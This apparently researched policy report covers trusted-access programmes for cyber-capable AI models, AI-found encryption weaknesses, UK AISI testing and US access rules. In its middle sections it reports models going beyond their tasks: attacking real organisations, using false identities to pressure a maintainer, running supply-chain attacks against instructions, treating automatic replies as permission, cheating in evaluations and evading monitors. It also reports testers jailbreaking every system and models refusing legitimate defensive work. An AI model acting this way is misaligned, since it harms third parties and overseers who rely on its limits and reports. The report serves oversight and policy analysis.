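Astra went first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and then to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version could review code for flaws but would not write exploits. Only a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies from the trusted access programme, could use Astra's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI declined to name them.

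Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests written to trick models into helping with attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The public service has further filters, so Astra's result doesn't mean that 8.5 per cent of real attacks would get through. The figure also doesn't measure how many legitimate requests Astra refused.

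OpenAI promised to extend advanced use of Astra to Daybreak Blue. Three months later it had barely begun. This is how OpenAI described the tiers on 30 November:

| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
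| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can't apply for Red, though OpenAI has admitted a few as exceptions. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets the same Astra as any paying customer. Anthropic, meanwhile, lets individuals apply for a limited form of Mythos 5.2. In April, CNN described the two companies' approaches as a sharp contrast, with OpenAI the more open, but Anthropic is now more open to individual researchers who want the newest models.

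Approved users also have to trust Astra itself. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of very hard tasks that tempted models to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI warned in its report that an absence of failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

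### Broad vetting and a small circle

Broad vetting is risky because it admits many people. If an identity check lets in one criminal per thousand applicants, a programme with 5,000 users has five. But limiting access to a few companies can admit just as many people, since fifty companies that each let a hundred employees use a model also have 5,000 users. Employers know their staff better than OpenAI knows an applicant who has shown a passport, which helps, though it did not prevent the Mythos Preview leak. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), reports that the group behind the leak guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits and used a contractor's access.

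The two failures differ more in the damage they could cause. An intruder in Glasswing could use nearly all of the model's capabilities, whereas an impostor in Daybreak Blue gets much less. The impostor could still do harm, because in May users with the middle level of access could already have the model write a demonstration of a published flaw, and a criminal could try to use that against hospitals that had not installed the patch. OpenAI can ban the impostor and knows whose documents he used, but the documents identify him only if they were his own.

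Broad vetting therefore makes sense for modest permissions, and limiting access to a small group makes sense for a model that will write and run new exploits. OpenAI now does both, using identity checks for the lower tier and selecting organisations for Red and Astra, much as Anthropic did in April.

The two approaches leave out different people. Broad vetting would admit many of the hospital and water-plant suppliers that Glasswing at first left out, but it excludes people who can't or won't provide identity documents, pay for an account, or buy a security key. A company can meet these requirements easily, but a volunteer who maintains a free program may not bother, even though thousands of other programs may include his. Both approaches also miss defenders who don't know they need to apply.

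When a small group gets early access, outsiders can check who is in it by reading the list of members, as they could with Glasswing's launch partners. OpenAI has refused to name Astra's first testers, so outsiders can't check that group, which makes it harder to answer the charge that developers pick winners in the security industry.

To assess the programme, outsiders would need to know how many people applied, how many OpenAI rejected and why, how long decisions took, and how many users it later suspended for abuse. Members' names would tell them little, and a programme with thousands of members can hardly publish them. OpenAI's announcements from February to September and its November help pages give none of these figures. The closest they come is in April, when OpenAI described a planned expansion to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams.

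Without such figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the programme reaches small defenders or mostly large security companies, or whether its checks keep criminals out. A low count of confirmed abuse would not prove that the checks work, because OpenAI might have missed some. An auditor could test them better by submitting false applications, with OpenAI's agreement, and counting how many it approved.

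## The December 2026 encryption warnings

A developer can also help defenders by sharing what its model has found without giving them access to the model. On 2 December 2026, for example, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting encryption in current use. The agencies did not name the companies or say which encryption was affected or how. Anthropic had published a result about newer encryption two days earlier, and some press reports confused this result with the agencies' announcement.

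### What the encryption protects

When a hospital sends test results to a specialist, encryption scrambles them so that nobody else can read them on the way. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let the hospital's computers check that a software update comes from the supplier. An attacker who could forge signatures could pass off malicious software as an update from the supplier.

These methods depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. RSA, one of the most common, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a huge number. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding those two factors from 3,233 takes longer, and RSA typically uses numbers more than 600 digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography does similar jobs but relies on a different problem. A quantum computer, which calculates using the effects of quantum physics,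 could solve both problems quickly if it were large enough, but nobody has built one that large.

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that experts think are too hard for both ordinary and quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued standards for it since 2024. These include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both use lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) with a regular structure that makes the calculations faster.

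Governments want people to switch encryption methods before a large quantum computer exists, because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls this strategy "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". If a patient's test results must stay private for 30 years, the encryption protecting them in 2026 has to hold until 2056.

### Anthropic's result of 30 November

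Anthropic had already reported in July that its model Mythos Preview had helped improve attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of a common encryption standard. No system in use needed changing, but HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

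On 16 November Anthropic privately sent new results, found by unreleased Claude models, to several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent researchers. It also told the US government. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, with proofs that a computer can check.

The main paper describes a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack has an advantage over older ones only when the lattices are very large. As a toy example, suppose an old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 65,536, the old attack takes 2^65,536 steps and the new one takes only 2^5,120. But at n = 256, the old attack is faster, taking 2^256 steps compared with 2^1,280 for the new one.

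The real standards use lattices built from components of size 256. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. Stronger versions add more components of the same size, so they are no closer to the sizes at which the attack would be useful.

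The panel expected others to improve the attack but did not know whether any improvement would threaten real systems. It advised people to keep moving to the NIST standards, at the highest security level they can manage, and to combine methods that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind both standards use. Its other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower.

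Rumours grew throughout the two weeks of private review, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer added to the rumours on 29 November by posting a link to the panel's website. On the morning of 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the RSA claim, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026).

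Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a draft, said publicly that the result did not concern RSA or affect the main cryptocurrencies. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that he later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me". Two weeks is not long to check such work, since two researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident in one of the July attacks. But Anthropic could have said in one sentence that RSA was unaffected without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

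### What officials announced and what they withheld

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told those who run or supply the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) says it was not clear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research. The NSA's use of the plural "companies" suggests that more than one developer had something to disclose.

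Later that day Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to adopt the NIST standards "as soon as possible". Robinson's *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* also lists SpaceX. The companies supported the government's advice but gave no details of the discoveries.

| | Anthropic's published result | The undisclosed discoveries |
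|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic, with unreleased Claude models | Unnamed AI companies |
| Encryption affected | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in theory | "Some" systems in use |
| What an attacker would need | A quantum computer and an impossible amount of computing | Not disclosed |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes | No |

Press reports make further claims that the agencies have not confirmed. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had received a briefing, which he described as separate from Anthropic's paper, and that he advised people to treat RSA and elliptic curves as affected.

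The NSA's technical guidance is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The agency still recommends lattice-based standards, which would be odd if lattices were its main worry. It told operators to remove several older methods, including some that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but none of those was approved for the government's sensitive networks. It also accepted a larger version of RSA as a stopgap, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew of an efficient way to break RSA at any size. Kobeissi said in Cybernews' *No longer a drill* that the claim that 256-bit curves are broken "remains a hypothesis".

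The NSA wrote that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, posed a "significant threat", while the joint statement denied an "immediate and widespread threat". These descriptions are compatible, because a threat could be serious but several years off, or immediate only for a few valuable targets that a hostile state would spend heavily to reach. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. IBTimes UK paraphrased it as neither immediate nor widespread, which is more reassuring than the agencies' wording. The title of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, overstated the warning, since no official had used the word "broken".

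### Why replacing encryption takes years

A software supplier can often patch a flaw in days or weeks because it has to change only its own program. Encryption works only when both ends use the same method. A hospital's records system exchanges data with laboratories, insurers and patients' browsers, and it can't drop the old method until all of them support the new one.

But first the hospital has to find every place it uses the old method. Many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, so the hospital may need a separate update from each supplier, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains. A scanner may also use a signature method built into its hardware to check its start-up software. If the manufacturer can't change that method, the hospital has to replace the scanner or isolate it. The NSA therefore wants buyers of new equipment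 to require post-quantum protection now, as well as "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap methods again without rebuilding the system.

Official timetables allow years for the move to post-quantum cryptography. An executive order that President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 to replace those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to finish. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also wants large organisations to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Cloudflare, which specialises in this work, started preparing in 2019. On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. Its transition would still take eight years if it meets the new deadline.

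Switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. If the hospital changes its encryption in 2031, a spy who has recorded its traffic since 2026 will still have five years of records to read once an attack exists. Forging a signature, however, requires a working attack while computers still accept the old method, so a hospital that replaces its signatures in time avoids this risk.

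### Acting on a warning without details

The finder of an ordinary software flaw can publish the details once a patch is out, but there is no equivalent point at which to publish the encryption discoveries. Publishing a practical attack could expose every system that had not yet switched encryption, perhaps for years. If the agencies said nothing, though, owners would have little reason to hurry. The agencies announced that a problem existed but kept its nature secret.

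The people they briefed can plan around the actual problem. On 1 December, Prince told Fortune that such results should go carefully to "critical parties" (Nolan, 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*). A day later he disclosed that his own company was one of them. Nobody has published the criteria for deciding which parties are critical. Two members of Congress had asked on 30 November for a classified briefing. Germany's cybersecurity agency gave no sign of having been briefed. It told the news agency AFP on 2 December only that it "cannot be ruled out" that AI could undermine current encryption, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*.

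Everyone else has to take the warning on trust. The general advice is fairly easy to accept, because moving to post-quantum cryptography was sensible before December and remains so whatever the companies found. Trusting the warning is much harder for a hospital deciding whether to replace a working scanner this year, since the answer may depend on which signature method is at risk. To judge Anthropic's result, the hospital's suppliers could rely on named cryptographers who had no duty to defend the company. Officials offered no outside assessment of the undisclosed discoveries. An independent panel could examine a secret result and publish only its judgement of how urgent the danger is, which would give outsiders a better reason to spend the money.

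Attackers also learn from the warning. RSA and elliptic curves were already obvious targets, so Prince's advice narrows the search only slightly. The news that a discovery exists is probably more useful, because it gives a hostile state reason to think that using a strong model on these problems might succeed. Secrecy is also unlikely to last as long as the migration. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag may differ in mathematics, but even one three times as long would end before 2030.

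Investors reacted before anyone could tell them what the discoveries were. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve signatures to establish who owns which coins, fell by as much as 14 per cent on 3 December, to its lowest level in more than two years. *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's shares rose 15 per cent the same day and relays complaints that Prince was fearmongering. His company sells protection against the danger he described, though it also brought forward its own costly deadline. When prices move this much, people can make money by trading on a briefing, so those who give briefings need rules about trading as well as secrecy.

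### Sharing a finding or sharing the model

A finding gives its recipient much less power than a model does. Someone with a stolen login to Mythos Preview can search any software for flaws, while a stolen description of an attack on encryption reveals only that attack. But a developer can monitor how a login is used and cancel it. It can't take back a mathematical method once someone has learned it, and a short document may be enough to pass the method on. If the attack works on encryption that billions of devices use, one leak could do more damage than weeks of unauthorised access to a model.

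The recipient's other duties also matter. The NSA protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications, so an unpublished attack could help it spy on countries that have not yet switched. Its public warning reduces that advantage, because foreign governments can read it and switch too. But they have to decide how fast to switch without knowing what the NSA knows.

Withholding a finding does little good if the developer then sells the model that produced it. Anthropic's lattice results came from unreleased models, but anyone might be able to use a later public model to rediscover an undisclosed attack, unless safeguards prevented it. The Standard repeats an unconfirmed report by The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption. Such a ban would leave OpenAI with fewer dangerous findings to protect, but it would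 also increase the chance that somebody less willing to warn defenders found a weakness first.

Defenders who receive only findings also depend on the developer to choose what to test. Chris Peikert, a member of the review panel, wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time to test encryption themselves. He and the panel also want companies to publish failed attacks and how much effort went into them. Anthropic did some of this in November, when it reported that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The panel considered the results on unstructured lattices meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. A hospital's suppliers can use that evidence, and no one has to keep it secret.

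## The UK AI Security Institute and access for other governments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to frontier models, often before release, and runs its own experiments on them. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results, by contrast, had the papers but not the models that produced the results. The British government set up AISI in 2023 within its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and by the end of 2025 its staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems. They measure what a model can do, and other bodies have to use the results to improve defences.

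### Access without a legal right

British law doesn't oblige any company to show AISI a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on the goodwill of AI companies. OpenAI called its agreement voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with AISI in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed to a collaboration in May 2026.

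The companies get expert testing in return. AISI's staff try to get past a model's safeguards and work with the developer on fixes. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

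Developers also let AISI switch off their filters, so its testers can see what a model would do for someone who had got past the safeguards, or for a vetted user given access without them.

AISI publishes results for named models, including some that their developers must have disliked, but its regular Trends Report makes no policy recommendations. The public may have to wait for these results. AISI published its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, two weeks after the model went on sale. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had seen the findings earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report.

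Voluntary access proved fragile in September. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 with AISI and gave no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. News reports differ on whether Washington requested or ordered this. AISI had no legal claim to the models, so the companies could withhold them even without an order.

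The American government wanted to be sure the models were secure first. That is a fair concern, but Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, says the companies couldn't stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, withholding models from an allied tester does little to reduce the larger risk, which is theft from the companies.

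The US government reversed its position by 12 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI has since received at least one unreleased model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested.

### Simulated attacks

AISI's simpler tests are self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

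A real attack takes many such steps in the right order. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

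| Simulated network | Model | Published | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
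| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. Two models that each succeed 45 per cent of the time would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time, so the improvement from three to six could partly be luck. Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial equipment, is better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because the April version never finished it. GPT-5.5's score had also risen, from 2 of 10 in AISI's report at the end of April.

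AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At the earlier rate, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, and at the later rate by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI can no longer use these exercises to find its limit.

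These simulations were easier for the attacker because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. In a hospital, a technician might notice strange logins at night and disconnect the server. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. Some hospitals have networks like that. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation, note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its general release caused no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 went on sale with safeguards, which AISI switches off for its tests.

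Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months on it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had separate areas for office work, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that a typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. One run took just over five hours. AISI had expected the test to last for months, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

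AISI lists many caveats. The network had no security team. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without a login.

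These conditions make it hard to say how either Astra model would do against a well-run company. They matter less for comparing the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and never succeeded. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because more computing power or a human guide could improve them.

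### Models that went beyond their task

Early access helps defenders only if the model does what they intend. A records supplier might ask a model to test one hospital's server, with the hospital's permission. If the model attacks another company's systems because that looks quicker, the supplier has unintentionally caused an attack.

AISI had a similar incident in July. Its staff gave seven models a hacking exercise, in 122 runs, with the developers' filters off and internet access so that the models could download tools. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that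 in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining nine runs must have been among Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five. That rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere, because in some runs the model used what an earlier run had left online, and AISI had set up some tasks so badly that the model had reason to think they were impossible within the rules. But in other runs Mythos 5 had the instructions it needed and still acted outside the rules.

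According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits. A human tester would hardly need to be told not to use the internet this way or deceive people, but AISI acknowledges that it hadn't specifically told the models.

AISI notes that no one can buy these models in the form it tested. But Glasswing partners also received Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, so in that respect the test resembled their situation more than an ordinary customer's. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI detected it through general security monitoring on 28 July and then stopped every run within an hour. The partners' staff may be slower than AISI to notice similar behaviour.

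In September AISI published a study of whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would do the same, this time entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed an attack on simulated outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When AISI stated the limits more clearly in the instructions, Astra still sometimes carried out the attack.

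Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. A security team that lets a model work overnight with automatic replies could easily make the testers' mistake. AISI's main doubt about the result is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also designed to block such attacks.

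By contrast, OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, and that it never cheated in the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. Both sets of findings could be right, because the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave, and a developer that corrects one kind of misbehaviour may miss another. A defender who plans to use Astra should therefore give more weight to the test that resembles the planned work than to an overall average.

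Such behaviour reached a real company in July, when AI agents breached Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (separate copies of the models) took part. They seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored.

Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff because the models' limits were tight, so the staff turned to an open-weight model. They ran it on their own machines, which also kept the sensitive attack data in-house, as ThreatDown, a security company's blog, noted. Trusted access solves the problem of refusals by loosening the limits for selected users, but it risks letting a model do too much, as happened when OpenAI loosened one model's limits.

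Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during tests. A testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly left them connected. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

In the AISI and Hugging Face cases, the models seem to have pursued the assigned task while ignoring limits that their users took for granted. AISI found some form of cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and models that admitted cheating often described it as allowed. The premise about intended behaviour is therefore partly false for defenders using the models of 2026. A records supplier can still use such a model fairly safely to read its own code on a machine with no internet connection. If the same model tests live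 systems, the supplier needs monitoring that can stop it immediately, which small suppliers are unlikely to have.

### From test results to better defences

AISI's findings reach most British organisations through the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. TRT Haber reported that the NCSC considers assessments from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

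Haigh's advice included disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, retiring equipment that nobody can patch, and practising for an attack. He also wanted organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Few hospitals will manage that, since even large companies take weeks to install a critical patch. Haigh said the advice wasn't new but had become more urgent.

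It is harder to show that the findings changed what public bodies do. The clearest example is AISI itself, which tightened internet access in its cyber tests and began adding live monitoring after the July incident. In October, Narayan announced a task force to protect government systems and said two pilots with frontier AI had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in those systems. He was also planning stricter rules on reporting AI-related breaches of critical infrastructure. But the heads of Britain's intelligence agencies had reportedly also warned ministers about AI attacks, so these measures can't be attributed to AISI's tests alone.

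Burnham had the Zero Energy findings before he said on 30 November that AI had reached a "tipping point". He said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 next year, which is a promise to negotiate but not yet a policy. An AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had kept millions of benefit claimants out of many online services for at least five days. The government hasn't said who was responsible.

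The same week, AISI's directors sent Burnham the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to a summary by Inc. Russia, a business magazine, they warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Public bodies could therefore learn about new capabilities late, even if they test models before release. AISI plans to propose standards on monitoring and transparency, but these would be voluntary too.

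### Europe's wait for Mythos

The European Union had more trouble than Britain getting access to Mythos. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, but EU institutions still had no access in mid-May, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI did give the European Commission access to its new model, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and that the Commission would then make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

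At the start of June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. ENISA had only an invitation at that point, though some early reports counted it as having access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explained that ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the access secure. Then the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet produced "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around September but did not get the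 newer Mythos 5.1.

| Institution | Model | Access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Mythos Preview | Tested in April |
| AISI (UK) | Mythos 5.1 | Withheld in September; US objection to early testing lifted in October |
| AISI (UK) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested before its November release |
| European Commission | An OpenAI model | Granted while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos |
| ENISA (EU) | Mythos 5 | Offered Glasswing membership in June; began testing around September |
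| ENISA (EU) | Mythos 5.1 | Not included when ENISA began testing |

Britain got early access without a law, while the EU waited months for access even though it was about to gain enforcement powers. Expertise and established relationships with the companies probably mattered more than legal powers. The EU's powers may have helped indirectly, though Regnier credited "constructive collaboration" when ENISA got access. Legal powers over Anthropic might not have helped much in June, when the US government had forbidden the company to serve foreigners.

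Delay also hurt ENISA's purpose more than AISI's. A late test still shows what a model can do, but a defender who gets a model late loses part of the head start over attackers. ENISA began about five months after Mythos Preview's launch, and much or all of the head start had gone by then, judging by AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. European hospitals benefited in the meantime from patches to American products such as Firefox, but they had no European body that could direct the model at software that matters mainly in Europe.

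Access for banks is less clear. The only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, JPMorganChase, is American. Anthropic said its June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries, but that doesn't show which banks or ministries were included. Other governments can learn from AISI without having the models. AISI agreed in May to share research findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety. Shared research helps a government understand the danger, but it isn't enough for engineers to repair government systems, such as those used to collect tax.

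A foreign government that builds its defences around an American model can lose access through a decision by the developer or the US government, and in 2026 both happened. The alternative is to run an open-weight model on its own machines, which nobody can switch off remotely. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the government would need to check carefully any code they write for sensitive systems. It would also start months behind the American companies' chosen partners and have no advantage over attackers who download the same model.

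## Executive Order 14409 and early access for US agencies

Until June 2026, no rule determined which US agencies would get a new American model first, and each agency had whatever access it could arrange with a developer. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for giving the federal government, and then selected companies, early access to models with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

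### Access before the order

The government's first agreements with developers were for testing. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

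On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies could take part. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. The commerce secretary had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for this work.

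CAISI's position was less secure than that suggests. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed that month over who should evaluate models. The administration seemed to favour the spy agencies. In June the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings. If the reports were right, American software makers would learn more from Britain's AISI, which publishes results for named models, than from their own government.

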